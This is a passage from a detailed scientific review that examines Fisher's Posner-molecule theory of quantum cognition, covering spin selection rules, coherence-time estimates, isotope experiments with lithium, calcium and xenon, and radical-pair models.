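4. Inside a neuron, two clusters bind, with a probability that depends on their spins. The bound pair then dissolves and releases its calcium.
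5. The calcium triggers the release of transmitter. Because the clusters in one neuron share entanglement with those in another, the two neurons tend to release transmitter together.

By "quantum cognition" Fisher means only that nuclear spins change how neurons fire and signal. The proposal does not address the hard problem.

### Why phosphorus

Electric fields disturb a nucleus only if its spin is greater than 1/2. A spin-1/2 nucleus responds only to magnetic fields, which are weak inside tissue. Among the body's common elements and ions, Fisher found only two with spin 1/2, hydrogen and phosphorus. Hydrogen nuclei are poor carriers of quantum information because they constantly hop between water molecules.

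The body keeps most of its phosphorus in phosphate groups, where four oxygen atoms surround each phosphorus atom, and almost all oxygen nuclei have no spin. But at the body's normal acidity, a hydrogen nucleus binds to a free phosphate ion, and the hydrogen's magnetism cuts the phosphorus spin's coherence time to about a second. Fisher therefore needed something without spin to take the hydrogen's place. Calcium does this in bone, which consists largely of calcium phosphate, and more than 99.8% of calcium nuclei have no spin.

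A phosphorus nucleus's isolation also limits its effect on chemistry. It is a much weaker magnet than the electrons in a bird's radical pairs, and like them it lacks the energy to push a chemical reaction one way or the other. Fisher relies instead on a rule about identical particles, which requires the joint quantum state of two phosphorus-31 nuclei to change sign if they trade places. He applies this rule to both the enzyme and the binding of clusters.

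### Splitting pyrophosphate

Pyrophosphate consists of two phosphates that share an oxygen atom. Its two phosphorus spins can be in the singlet state, which reverses sign when the spins are exchanged, or in one of three triplet states, which do not. Swapping the nuclei completely requires both exchanging their spins and giving the ion half a turn, and together these must reverse the sign of the overall state. In the singlet, exchanging the spins already reverses the sign, so the half turn must leave the rotational state unchanged. In a triplet, the half turn must reverse the sign. The spins therefore restrict how the ion can rotate, even though they exert almost no force.

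In water the ion tumbles so fast that the restriction makes no practical difference, but the enzyme pyrophosphatase has to bring the ion to rest before splitting it. In Fisher's model, the ion first lies along one axis of the enzyme's pocket and must make a quarter turn to reach the position where magnesium ions loosen its central bond. It can turn clockwise or anticlockwise, and the two routes leave the phosphorus atoms in swapped positions. The contributions of the two routes add for a singlet but cancel for a triplet, so a triplet ion cannot turn and does not split. All the phosphates that leave the enzyme should then come in singlet pairs.

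The cancellation is exact only if both directions of turning are equally easy. They need not be, because proteins have no mirror symmetry, and Fisher accepts that a small share of triplets would get through. The cancellation also fails if the direction of turning leaves a trace in the ion's surroundings. Pyrophosphate carries four negative charges and sits among magnesium ions and water, where charged particles lose coherence almost at once. Fisher's model also describes pyrophosphatase, which works mainly inside cells, but the proposal needs entangled phosphates outside them. Outside cells, the main enzyme that splits pyrophosphate is alkaline phosphatase, which attaches to one end of the ion and so treats its two halves differently.

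*Quantum Indistinguishability in Chemical Reactions* (2017), by Fisher and the physicist Leo Radzihovsky, develops the rule for chemical reactions in general and states that the two phosphates are entangled provided that only singlet pyrophosphate reacts. No experiment has shown that only the singlet form reacts.

Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, object that such selection rules overlook nuclear spin relaxation. Magnetic interactions inside a tumbling molecule turn singlets into triplets and back, and if this happens fast enough the rules have no effect. *NMR of 31P Nuclear Spin Singlet States in Organic Diphosphates* (2021) reports creating phosphorus singlets in ADP and NAD, two common molecules in cells. The singlets decayed faster than ordinary phosphorus magnetisation. Across related compounds, measured singlet lifetimes range from under half a second to a few tens of seconds.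 These are long compared with the milliseconds an enzyme needs, so relaxation does not obviously spoil the splitting step. Outside the enzyme it would even help, by continually replacing the singlets that the enzyme uses up.

Gassab and colleagues make a stronger criticism in their 2026 review. They say that producing and maintaining entanglement through pyrophosphate is inefficient in realistic spin models. The study they cite, a 2022 preprint by David Korenchan and colleagues, is about how long singlets last in pyrophosphate, which bears much more directly on maintenance than on whether the enzyme selects singlets.

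### Whether the clusters exist

In 1975 Aaron Posner and Foster Betts noticed that the crystal structure of bone mineral contains units of nine calcium ions and six phosphate ions. More than twenty years later, Kazuo Onuma and Atsuo Ito shone light through artificial body fluid and found particles about a nanometre across that seemed stable for months. Electron microscopy later showed free-floating particles of the same size, which merged into solid calcium phosphate near a seed crystal.

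Swift, Fisher and Van de Walle (2017), in *Posner molecules*, take this as strong evidence that the clusters float freely in solution, but acknowledge that nobody has conclusively identified the particles, since a particle of the right size could have a different composition. To help chemists recognise a Posner molecule, they calculated which infrared wavelengths it should absorb, although water also absorbs infrared strongly, which makes the measurement hard.

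If the clusters form in the brain, they may not be pure. Swift and colleagues calculated how the energy changes when other ions replace the calcium at the centre, and found that two sodium ions lower it by 0.86 electronvolts, more than thirty times the thermal energy. Sodium is about a hundred times more concentrated than free calcium in the fluid around neurons, and its only stable isotope has spin 3/2. Many Posner molecules in the brain might therefore have nuclei at their centre that disrupt the phosphorus spins. Swift and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about sodium, but they expect any impurity with a nuclear spin to significantly affect the phosphorus spins.

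### How spin could affect binding

In the calculated structure, eight calciums sit at the corners of a slightly squashed cube, a ninth sits at its centre, and a phosphate sits on each face. The squashing leaves one axis of threefold symmetry, so a third of a turn about this axis moves each phosphorus to where another was. This is equivalent to an even number of swaps, so it must leave the combined state of spins and rotation unchanged. The spin part alone can pick up one of three phases, which Fisher labels with a pseudospin of 0, +1 or −1, and the rotational part must cancel this phase.

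Two clusters must stop rotating relative to each other to bind. In Fisher's model, they can do so only if their pseudospins add up to zero; otherwise they drift apart again. A cluster's six spins have 64 possible states, of which 24 have pseudospin 0, 20 have +1 and 20 have −1. Two unrelated clusters could therefore bind in about a third of their encounters.

All of this depends on the cluster's symmetry. Swift and colleagues found that the symmetric structure lies 0.06 electronvolts above slightly distorted ones, about twice the thermal energy. They then displaced its atoms at random by 0.1 ångströms, let the structure settle, and repeated this five times. No atom ended up more than 0.008 ångströms from its symmetric position, so they treated the cluster as symmetric on average. But displacements this small will not lead to very different structures.

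Wider searches have found lopsided structures. Player and Hore cite calculations by Lin and Chiu that account for water, in which two lopsided structures are more stable than the symmetric one. Agarwal, Aiello and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamical Ensemble of the Posner Molecule is not Symmetric*, simulated the motion of the atoms from eight starting structures and found that the cluster keeps changing shape and mostly has little symmetry. In a lopsided cluster, the six phosphorus nuclei are not all in equivalent positions. A third of a turn no longer restores the original arrangement, so the rule about identical nuclei does not restrict binding in this way.

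The binding raises another problem. When Swift and colleagues brought two rigid clusters together, the energy fell by 1.04 electronvolts. It fell by another 3.95 electronvolts when they let the atoms relax, which deformed both clusters. If clusters begin to deform while they are still turning, the argument for rigid symmetric bodies may not apply to them. The calculation also leaves out water, which should weaken the attraction at a distance. Fisher's proposal also requires a bound pair to fall apart soon afterwards, but clusters that bind strongly might collect more clusters and grow into solid calcium phosphate, as they are thought to do in bone.

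### From three weeks to less than a second

Fisher's estimate of the spins' lifetime can be reconstructed from two rates. The hydrogen nuclei of nearby water make a phosphorus spin precess about 10³ times a second, which by itself would scramble the spin within a millisecond. But the cluster tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, so the direction of the disturbance changes every 10⁻¹¹ seconds, and in that time the spin turns only about 10⁻⁸ of a full rotation. These small turns are in random directions, so n of them add up to only about √n times one turn. The spin therefore loses its direction after about 10¹⁶ turns, which take 10⁵ seconds, or about a day.

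Swift and colleagues calculated a spin relaxation time of 21 days, or longer for the pseudospin. They included only one hydrogen nucleus, 0.7 nanometres from the cluster's centre, although in water about two hundred would lie within a nanometre. They also assumed that the cluster spins as freely as it would in a gas, changing direction every 4×10⁻¹² seconds. Player and Hore allowed for the drag of water and got 5.8×10⁻¹¹ seconds. The relaxation rate is proportional to this time, so the correction alone reduces 21 days to about a day and a half.

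Player and Hore also identified a much stronger disturbance that both estimates had left out: the magnetism of the five other phosphorus nuclei in the same cluster, the nearest about half a nanometre away. Including it cuts the lifetime of a singlet shared between two clusters to 37 minutes. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (Adams and Petruccione, 2025) describes this as a revised estimate of over half an hour, but Player and Hore present it as a strict upper limit and suspect that a few seconds is more likely. A cluster that sticks to a protein or membrane tumbles more slowly and relaxes faster. Dissolved oxygen and metal ions are strongly magnetic and could also disturb the spins. Clusters may also swap phosphates with the surrounding fluid, which replaces an entangled spin with a random one.

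The electrons between the nuclei in a cluster also couple the nuclear spins, so the spins slowly exchange directions. Tumbling does not average out this interaction. If the two original nuclei start as a singlet, the probability of finding them in that state drops from 1 to 1/4, the value for two random spins, within a second. In this situation, the pair is entangled only while the probability is above 1/2. In a symmetric cluster, the probability sometimes rises above 1/2 again as the oscillations come back into phase.

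Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues (2022), in *The Biological Qubit*, repeated the calculation for 102 structures taken from their simulations, recalculating the couplings for each. In 95% of them, the entanglement disappeared in less than a second. In the longest-lasting case, it revived briefly after 119 seconds. Symmetry made little difference on average, because the main factor was the number of phosphorus nuclei. Two Posner molecules without symmetry have about two million different oscillation frequencies, so the oscillations almost never come back into phase.

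A calcium phosphate dimer, Ca₆(PO₄)₄, has four phosphorus nuclei instead of the Posner molecule's six, and a pair of dimers has only 7,380 frequencies. Agarwal and colleagues found that entanglement between dimers lasts for hundreds of seconds, with revivals, in all six stable structures they examined. They suggest that dimers may carry entanglement better than Posner molecules. But no one appears to have observed this dimer, and it may not last. The most stable Posner structure is lower in energy than the most stable dimer by about 1.3 electronvolts per Ca₃(PO₄)₂ unit, some fifty times the thermal energy, so dimers could lower their energy by merging. Most dimer structures also lack the threefold axis that Fisher's binding rule requires, so they would need a different way of affecting chemistry.

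| Source | System | Main cause of loss | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift and colleagues | Posner molecule | one hydrogen nucleus nearby | 21 days |
| Fisher | Posner molecule | hydrogen nuclei in water | about a day |
| Player and Hore, upper limit | two Posner molecules | other phosphorus nuclei in each cluster | 37 minutes |
| Player and Hore, expected | two Posner molecules | the same, plus realistic conditions | a few seconds |
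| Agarwal and colleagues | two Posner molecules | couplings among six nuclei | under 1 second in 95% of structures |
| Agarwal and colleagues | two dimers | couplings among four nuclei | 100 to 1,000 seconds |
| Fisher | free phosphate | attached hydrogen nucleus | about 1 second |

The figures for clusters are all calculated, and they do not all measure the same quantity. The couplings in Agarwal and colleagues' calculation act within each cluster separately, so they cannot reduce the total entanglement between two clusters. They move it from the original pair of nuclei to larger groups, which a calculation that follows one pair does not include. Fisher's binding rule involves all six nuclei, and in a symmetric cluster these couplings leave the pseudospin unchanged. The sub-second figure is therefore weaker evidence against his scheme than it appears, and Player and Hore's limit of a few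 seconds is more relevant. This defence works only for symmetric clusters. In asymmetric ones the couplings also change the pseudospin, so asymmetry weakens the proposal in two ways.

In *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues give a more encouraging calculation. They modelled a phosphate as one central spin surrounded by others and found that entanglement between two such central spins lasted longest when each had four neighbours, the number of oxygens in phosphate. But they call it a toy model, and it cannot show how long entanglement would last in a real phosphate. It gives the oxygen nuclei a spin of 1/2, whereas ordinary oxygen nuclei have none, and its time has no units.

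### What the entanglement would add

Suppose that clusters a and a′ are entangled so that their pseudospins always add up to zero, with each value equally likely, and that the same is true of b and b′. Clusters a and b enter one neuron, and a′ and b′ enter another. If the pseudospins of a and b add up to zero, so do those of a′ and b′, and both pairs can bind. Otherwise, neither pair can.

| | Both pairs bind | Only one binds | Neither binds |
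|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled clusters | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Unrelated clusters | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

The two neurons would tend to receive their extra calcium at the same time. A third neuron that gets input from both might fire only when the inputs coincide, so the correlation could affect the network.

In both rows of the table, the pair in each neuron binds a third of the time, whatever happens in the other neuron, so entanglement carries no signal here either. Fisher writes that binding in one place can change the probability of binding in another, but this is true only for someone who already knows the first result, for whom the probability becomes 1 or 0.

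The correlation in this example does not require entanglement. Fisher's formula for the joint probability contains only the probabilities of the pseudospin combinations, so a classical mixture of clusters prepared with opposite pseudospins, like the gloves in separate boxes, would give identical results. The neurons would have to test at least two incompatible properties of the clusters to do anything that preset values could not. Pseudospin depends on which six nuclei share a cluster, so dissolving clusters and regrouping their phosphates might provide a second property. However, the proposal includes no process that controls the regrouping.

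The correlation also requires that a meets b in one neuron and a′ meets b′ in the other. If a′ meets some other cluster c instead, the two binding events are independent. Among a thousand clusters, a′ has roughly a one in a thousand chance of meeting b′ first. Fisher envisages clouds of clusters with many entanglement links, which would help, but he doesn't estimate how many links would be needed.

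In *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017), Nicole Yunger Halpern and Elizabeth Crosson ask what the spins could accomplish if Fisher's chemistry worked. They treat its steps as operations on quantum information and examine how well Posner molecules could store, transmit and process it. To make the problem manageable, they sometimes assume complete control over the atoms and molecules, and they also leave out environmental noise. Their analysis therefore indicates what Posner molecules could do in principle. In a brain, with no one directing the clusters, they would probably do far less.

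### Getting into the neuron

Neurons release transmitter from vesicles, small sacs that fuse with the cell's outer membrane. They then pull the membrane back in, along with a little of the surrounding fluid. Fisher proposes that Posner molecules enter with the fluid and dissolve as the inside of the vesicle turns acidic. A protein called VGLUT would then move the phosphates out into the cell, where they combine with calcium into new Posner molecules. VGLUT mainly loads vesicles with the transmitter glutamate, but its discoverers identified it in 1994 as a phosphate transporter, and it takes up phosphate when frog eggs are made to produce it.

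*A New Spin on Neural Processing*, a 2016 article by Fisher and two medical researchers, Carol Weingarten and Murali Doraiswamy, describes the same route. The spins leave their protective clusters halfway along it. Fisher puts the coherence time of a free phosphate at about a second, so the phosphates have to leave the vesicle and form new clusters within that time.

The arriving phosphates would also mix with ordinary phosphate. At a concentration of one millimole per litre, a nerve terminal with a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres contains about 60,000 phosphate ions, nearly all with random spins. A new cluster would take its six phosphates from this mixture, so few clusters would contain even one of the arriving phosphates. New clusters may not form at all. Swift and colleagues, including Fisher, consider Posner molecules unlikely in the main fluid of the cell, where calcium is scarce. Fisher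 relies on the burst of calcium that accompanies transmitter release, but it fades within a fraction of a second. Retrieving and acidifying a vesicle usually takes longer, so the phosphates would probably have to wait for a later impulse.

If a pair of clusters forms, binds and dissolves, it releases 18 calcium ions. Thousands enter a nerve terminal with each impulse, so for 18 more to make a difference, the pair would have to dissolve very close to a vesicle that is ready to fuse.

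Slow diffusion also limits the proposal. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a Posner molecule would take 14 hours to diffuse one centimetre through water. In one second it would cover about 0.05 millimetres. Entanglement that lasts a second could therefore connect neighbouring synapses but not distant parts of the brain.

### Measurements that could decide the matter

The cheapest decisive experiments can be done without neurons. Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured coherence in Posner clusters. Chemists could prepare a solution of clusters, confirm their composition and measure the phosphorus spin lifetime with nuclear magnetic resonance. A lifetime well below a second would be too short for the later steps in Fisher's proposal. The enzyme step could also be tested. If the enzyme splits only pyrophosphate in the singlet state, the leftover pyrophosphate should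 contain fewer singlets than usual. An experimenter could look for this shortage by using enough enzyme to split the pyrophosphate faster than its spins relax.

Fisher suggests a test of every step in the chain before the neuron. An experimenter would split a solution of entangled clusters between two containers, make both more acidic so that bound pairs dissolve, and look for flashes of calcium-sensitive dye that occur in both at the same time. Coincident flashes would be remarkable, but they would not prove entanglement, because pseudospins fixed in advance would also produce them. They would also be hard to detect in a large sample. If each container held 10¹² clusters, even perfectly matched partners would change the total signal by only about one part in a million, so the containers would have to be microscopic droplets.

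Any such test needs a control that changes the spins and little else. Fisher mentions magnetic fields that vary in space and time, and wonders whether they help explain the effects of magnetic brain stimulation. But a field that is uniform across a cluster turns all six spins together and leaves the pseudospin unchanged. The field of a stimulation coil changes by roughly 100 tesla per metre, so its strength differs by only about 5×10⁻⁸ tesla across a cluster. A pulse lasting less than a millisecond would turn the spins on opposite sides of the cluster by less than a thousandth of a revolution relative to each other.

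Calcium isotopes offer a better control, because calcium-43 has a nuclear spin while calcium-42 and calcium-44 have none. If clusters made with calcium-43 bound differently from those made with either neighbour, mass could not easily explain it, because the mass of calcium-43 lies between the other two. The next section describes the closest experiment so far, which compared calcium-43 with calcium-40 in living mice.

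Fisher has worked with chemists to study how lithium isotopes affect the formation of calcium phosphate in solution, and Adams and Petruccione report that the two stable isotopes have different effects. This difference could mean that nuclear spin affects how calcium phosphate assembles, but the isotopes also differ in mass. The result is not evidence that clusters in separate places are entangled. To establish that, Gassab and colleagues call for direct detection of the clusters in living tissue, measurements of spin lifetimes under the same conditions, and correlations that no classical mixture could produce.

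## Isotopes of lithium, calcium and xenon, and the radical-pair explanation

Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons and electrons, so their chemistry is almost identical. They differ in how many neutrons they have, which changes the mass of the nucleus and often its spin. If two isotopes affect an animal differently and mass cannot explain it, spin is the likely cause.

Isotopes that differ in nuclear spin also differ in mass, so it is hard to rule out mass as the cause of a difference in their effects. Lithium-7 is 17% heavier than lithium-6, and both have nuclear spin (3/2 and 1 respectively), so a lithium experiment compares a stronger nuclear magnet with a weaker one. Calcium-43 has spin 7/2 and is 7.5% heavier than calcium-40, which has no spin. Xenon gives the cleanest comparison of the three, because xenon-131 has spin 3/2 and xenon-132 has none, while their masses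 differ by less than 1%.

### Lithium in rats

Doctors have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for more than seventy years without knowing exactly how it works. Natural lithium is about 92% lithium-7, and the rest is lithium-6. Lithium interests Fisher because its ion might replace the calcium at the centre of a Posner molecule, where the two isotopes would disturb the phosphorus spins to different degrees.

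Sechzer, Lieberman and colleagues made an early comparison of the isotopes' effects on behaviour in *Aberrant Parenting and Delayed Offspring Development in Rats Exposed to Lithium* (1986). They put natural lithium, lithium-6 or lithium-7 into the orange drink that was the rats' only fluid, from before mating until the pups were 28 days old. The planned dose was 2 millimoles per kilogram of body weight a day, but the mothers consumed up to 3.7. Mothers on lithium-7 built no nests and seldom nursed. Mothers on lithium-6 built very high nests, groomed their pups excessively and nursed them for long periods. At four months, the lithium-6 mothers' pups crossed 45% fewer squares of a test box than untreated rats did, and the lithium-7 mothers' pups crossed 15% fewer.

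The evidence for the striking contrast between the mothers is poor. The ratings are words such as "average" and "excessive", without numbers. Litters were trimmed to eight pups and each treatment had 13 to 16 pups, which suggests about two mothers per group. A second experiment at double the dose seems to have had one per group.

Ettenberg, Ayala and colleagues (2020) ran a much better experiment, reported in *Differential effects of lithium isotopes in a ketamine-induced hyperactivity model of mania*. Fisher, who was one of them, holds a patent on treating bipolar disorder with lithium isotopes. They fed 80 male rats measured portions of peanut-butter mash containing natural lithium, lithium-6, lithium-7 or ordinary salt. The lithium dose was 2 millimoles per kilogram a day for 41 days. On the last 11 days, 16 rats on each diet also received ketamine (25 milligrams per kilogram), which makes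 rats run about and serves as a rough model of mania. Infrared beams recorded their movement for an hour on each of the last four days.

On the first test, all three kinds of lithium reduced running by about the same amount. By the fourth, lithium-6 reduced it more and for longer than the other two. At the peak of activity, 25 minutes into that test, the lithium-6 rats were significantly less active than every other ketamine group, while the rats on natural lithium and lithium-7 no longer differed significantly from those on salt. But when activity was averaged over time and over the first and last tests, the difference among the four diets fell just short of significance. The result needs repeating with the 25-minute comparison fixed in advance.

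Ettenberg and colleagues measured lithium in the blood of 28 rats and found therapeutic levels in all three groups, but this does not show how much reached the brain. They cite older work in which lithium-6 entered the rat cortex more readily, and a higher dose in the brain would explain a stronger effect even if spin played no role. In *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity*, Delacour, Deline and colleagues (2025) put the older figure at about 1.5 times as much lithium-6 as lithium-7 in the cortex. But more recent measurements, some by members of the same team, found no preference for either isotope in mitochondria, detached nerve endings or cultured neurons.

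Most of the obvious molecular targets also show no difference between the isotopes. Delacour and colleagues list null results for two enzymes long suspected of causing lithium's effects, for a sodium channel, and for the transporter that exchanges lithium for calcium in mitochondria. The exception is the amount of calcium that mitochondria can store, on which lithium-7 had the larger effect. This is not easy to reconcile with the behavioural results, where lithium-6 had the larger effect.

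A preprint by Esmaeilpour and colleagues, *Giant and Opposite Lithium Isotope Effects on Rat Hippocampus Synaptic Activity*, reports that the isotopes change synaptic transmission in opposite directions in slices of rat brain. If this holds up, it is harder to explain by differences in uptake, since a higher dose usually strengthens an effect rather than reversing it. But some drugs do reverse their effect at higher doses, so the experiment needs to test each isotope across a full range of concentrations.

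### Lithium and calcium in calcium phosphate

Mitochondria store calcium as amorphous calcium phosphate, which many chemists think consists of Posner clusters. Delacour and colleagues report that lithium enters this material in the test tube and that the two isotopes form different aggregates.

The isotopes' different masses offer an ordinary explanation, because mass affects zero-point energy, the energy that a vibrating atom keeps even at absolute zero. A lighter atom held by the same forces vibrates faster and has more of this energy. Lithium-6 can vibrate up to 8% faster than lithium-7, because √(7.016/6.015) is 1.08. When held tightly in a solid, lithium-6 therefore has slightly more energy and is slightly easier to dislodge. The resulting preference for lithium-7 is typically a few per cent for each ion, but it could build up as the solid grows ion by ion. Zero-point energy is a quantum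 effect, but it doesn't require entanglement or depend on nuclear spin.

Calcium isotopes allow a sharper test of Fisher's proposal, since calcium-43 in a Posner molecule should disrupt the phosphorus spins and calcium-40 should not. Anaesthesia researchers at Tongji Medical College in Wuhan injected two microlitres of calcium chloride solution into a fluid-filled cavity of the mouse brain, using calcium-43 in one group and natural calcium, which is 97% calcium-40, in another. A third group received salt water, and a fourth received EGTA, a chemical that binds calcium. Before and after the injection, the researchers measured the concentration of sevoflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic, at which each mouse lost its righting reflex. The analysis included 51 of the 60 mice.

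| Injection | Mice | Sevoflurane before | Sevoflurane after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water | 12 | 1.01% | 0.98% |
| EGTA | 13 | 1.00% | 1.10% |
| Calcium-40 | 13 | 0.98% | 0.82% |
| Calcium-43 | 13 | 0.98% | 0.80% |

Both isotopes made the mice easier to anaesthetise, by the same amount within experimental error. The team concluded that it had disproved Fisher's proposal, partly because extra calcium should have produced more Posner molecules and made the mice more alert. That part of the argument is weak because extra calcium outside neurons makes them less excitable for ordinary reasons, which could hide any effect of Posner molecules.

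The isotope comparison is stronger because both groups received the same amount of calcium. The injection contained roughly twice as much calcium as a mouse's cerebrospinal fluid normally holds. If it mixed evenly, more than half of the calcium in the fluid would have been calcium-43, and almost every nine-calcium cluster formed there would have contained at least one calcium-43 nucleus. The data rule out a difference of more than about a tenth in the sevoflurane dose between the groups. Fisher could still argue that clusters elsewhere in the brain were exposed to little of the injected calcium, or that anaesthetic dose is a poor measure of the effects of entangled phosphorus.

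### Xenon in mice

The same laboratory had earlier obtained the most surprising isotope result, using xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything yet is an anaesthetic. For *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups, one for each isotope. Xenon is too weak to use conveniently alone, so every mouse also breathed 0.50% isoflurane. The team then found the xenon concentration at which half the mice lost the righting reflex.

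| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed with isoflurane | Xenon needed alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% |

Mass is an unlikely cause. The two isotopes with spin are also the two lightest, but the effect does not follow mass smoothly. It jumps between xenon-131 and xenon-132, which differ by one neutron, and hardly changes between xenon-132 and xenon-134, which differ by two. How strongly xenon sticks to a protein also depends largely on its polarizability, the ease with which an electric field distorts the atom, and the calculated polarizability is the same for all four isotopes. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, estimated that differences in nuclear volume change the size of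 the whole atom by at most one part in ten thousand.

The right-hand column overstates the precision. The effects of anaesthetics roughly add up, so if isoflurane supplies a fraction f of the anaesthesia and the mouse also needs X% xenon, the concentration of xenon needed alone would be X/(1 − f)%. The published figures imply that f is about 0.78, so the calculation multiplies the measured difference by about 4.6. The errors should increase by the same factor, but the published errors stay the same.

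A difference in isoflurane sensitivity between groups of mice could also look like an isotope effect. If one group had needed 0.73% isoflurane instead of 0.64% to lose the reflex, its xenon requirement would have risen from 15% to 22% even with identical xenon. Random assignment makes such a large gap unlikely, especially in both spin groups at once. Xenon and isoflurane might also interfere with each other. Both can occupy the same site on the NMDA receptor, a channel that excites neurons, and Wang and Ozturk suggest that a small amount of xenon might displace isoflurane and weaken its effect.

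Li, Lu and colleagues proposed that xenon nuclei with spin take part in conscious processing and so partly cancel the gas's anesthetic effect. Their experiment cannot show this because it measured a reflex, and spin could have had its effect anywhere between the lungs and the receptor. Wang and Ozturk built a model of the result, but they warn that every interpretation, including theirs, depends on whether the finding can be reproduced.

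### How a radical pair works

Radical pairs, the leading explanation of the magnetic sense of birds, could also make a reaction sensitive to isotopes. A pair's two electrons usually start out as a singlet, because they shared an orbital before the reaction separated them. If electron A is near a magnetic nucleus and electron B is not, the nucleus turns A's spin but not B's, and the pair gradually takes on triplet character. Two electrons that share an orbital must have opposite spins, so only a singlet pair can recombine. The radicals in a triplet pair tend to separate and react with something else.

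In the simplest case, A feels one nucleus of spin 1/2 and there is no outside magnetic field. If a is the strength of the coupling between electron and nucleus, expressed as a frequency in radians per second, the probability that the pair is a singlet at time t is

P(t) = 5/8 + (3/8) cos(at)

The probability P that the pair is a singlet starts at 1 and falls to 1/4 after half a cycle. If the nucleus has no spin, P stays at 1. Changing the isotope can therefore turn the oscillation on or off, which changes the proportions of the chemical products.

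*Magnetic field effects in biology from the perspective of the radical pair mechanism* (Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon, 2022) collects reports of isotope effects that radical pairs might explain. Simon, Jordan Smith and colleagues had applied the idea to xenon in 2021. Other researchers had detected signals consistent with free electrons in fruit flies exposed to xenon, and Smith and colleagues proposed that a radical pair forms at xenon's binding site, probably in the NMDA receptor. In their model, xenon-129 and xenon-131 alter the yield of the pair's products, but xenon-132 and xenon-134 do not. With suitable values for its unknown quantities, the model reproduces the mouse data.

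Wang and Ozturk raise three objections. Light creates the radical pairs in a bird's eye, and it is unclear what would create them in the dark at an anaesthetic's binding site. Thermal noise might destroy the spin correlation too soon. No known chemical pathway leads from a changed reaction yield to unconsciousness. The first and third objections are serious. The second is weaker than they suggest. They compare the pair's lifetime with the milliseconds that signalling takes, but the spins only have to stay correlated until the pair reacts.

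Their own model relies on chiral-induced spin selectivity, the tendency of left- or right-handed molecules to let electrons of one spin through more easily. They assume that nuclei of one spin direction also enter a binding site more easily, with an energy difference of 0.05 electronvolts, and the model then reproduces the shift in potency. But that figure comes from measurements on electrons. Nuclear spins typically interact with electrons at energies a thousand or more times smaller, and the model's effect disappears below about 0.02 electronvolts. The predicted equilibrium concentrations also depend on how fast the spins relax, which should be impossible without a source of energy because relaxation rates cannot change a true equilibrium. Their proposed experiments are more useful than the model. One would measure whether the isotopes dissolve equally well in oil, and another would apply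 pure isotopes to NMDA receptors.

### Fitting the lithium data

Zadeh-Haghighi and Simon (2021), in *Entangled radicals may explain lithium effects on hyperactivity*, used a radical-pair model to explain the Ettenberg data. Over an hour, rats on lithium-7 ran 25,630 centimetres and rats on lithium-6 ran 20,112, a ratio of about 1.3. The modelled pair consists of a flavin, which is a vitamin-derived part of many enzymes, and superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen. A lithium ion sits beside the superoxide. In the model, lithium-7 gives a higher triplet yield than lithium-6, and they compare the ratio of the yields with the ratio of the distances.

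Superoxide is a poor partner because its electron spin loses its direction within nanoseconds as the molecule tumbles. Mouhamed, Al-Khalili and Sacchi (2026), in *Lithium isotope effects and magnetic interactions in flavin–ascorbyl radical pairs*, included this loss and found that the ratio of yields stayed between 0.97 and 1.02. They replaced superoxide with the ascorbyl radical, which forms from vitamin C and keeps its spin direction for about a microsecond. The ratio rose to 1.16 in the Earth's magnetic field and to about 1.2 when the pair reacted faster.

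The source of that ratio is easy to see, because the best fits have pairs that react within a few nanoseconds, before the spins have turned far. In that limit the triplet yield is approximately

Σ a²I(I + 1)/(2k²)

Here k is the reaction rate, I is the spin of each nucleus, and the sum runs over all the nuclei that couple to the electrons. Mouhamed and colleagues include three nuclei and give the couplings in millitesla.

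| Nucleus | Coupling a | Spin I | a²I(I + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen in flavin | 0.606 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Hydrogen in ascorbyl | 0.423 | 1/2 | 0.13 |
| Lithium-7 | 0.224 | 3/2 | 0.19 |
| Lithium-6 | 0.083 | 1 | 0.01 |

The totals are 1.06 with lithium-7 and 0.88 with lithium-6, so their ratio is 1.2. At the chosen rate of 7×10⁸ per second, the formula gives triplet yields of 3.3% and 2.8%, close to the 2.6% to 3.1% from the full calculation.

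The table also shows the model's weaknesses. The flavin has other magnetic nuclei nearby, including a hydrogen that couples noticeably, and each one adds the same amount to both totals, which moves the ratio closer to 1. The calculation also assumes that every ascorbyl radical has a lithium ion attached, although sodium and potassium are far more abundant in the brain. If one radical in ten had lithium, the ratio would be 1.02.

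The model also doesn't easily explain why lithium calms rats at all. Without lithium the total is 0.87, almost the same as with lithium-6, so untreated rats should run about as little as rats on lithium-6. In the experiment, rats on ordinary salt ran more. For the model to fit, lithium would have to displace a more strongly magnetic ion, such as sodium, or work mainly by some other route, with the radical pair explaining only the difference between isotopes. Mouhamed and colleagues call the comparison between yields and running distances a coarse approximation and say it is unknown how the chemistry leads to the behaviour.

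### What a magnet should do

A magnetic field can be used to test the radical-pair explanation without changing the mass of the lithium ions or the amount that enters the brain, because it acts on the electrons of the radical pair. A strong field shifts the energy of two of the three triplet states away from that of the singlet, so the nuclei can no longer mix those two states with the singlet, and the triplet yield falls.

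In the fast-reaction limit, the formula above acquires a factor of

1/3 + (2/3)k²/(k² + ω²)

Here ω is the rate at which the field turns an electron spin, 1.76×10⁸ radians per second for each millitesla. At Mouhamed and colleagues' rate, a field of 4 millitesla, about 80 times the Earth's, should cut the triplet yield by a third, and a field of 20 millitesla should cut it by almost two-thirds. Both isotopes lose the same proportion, so the ratio between their yields hardly changes, rising from 1.16 to about 1.17 in the full calculation. The Earth's field should make no noticeable difference, because it turns an electron spin by less than one degree before the pair reacts.

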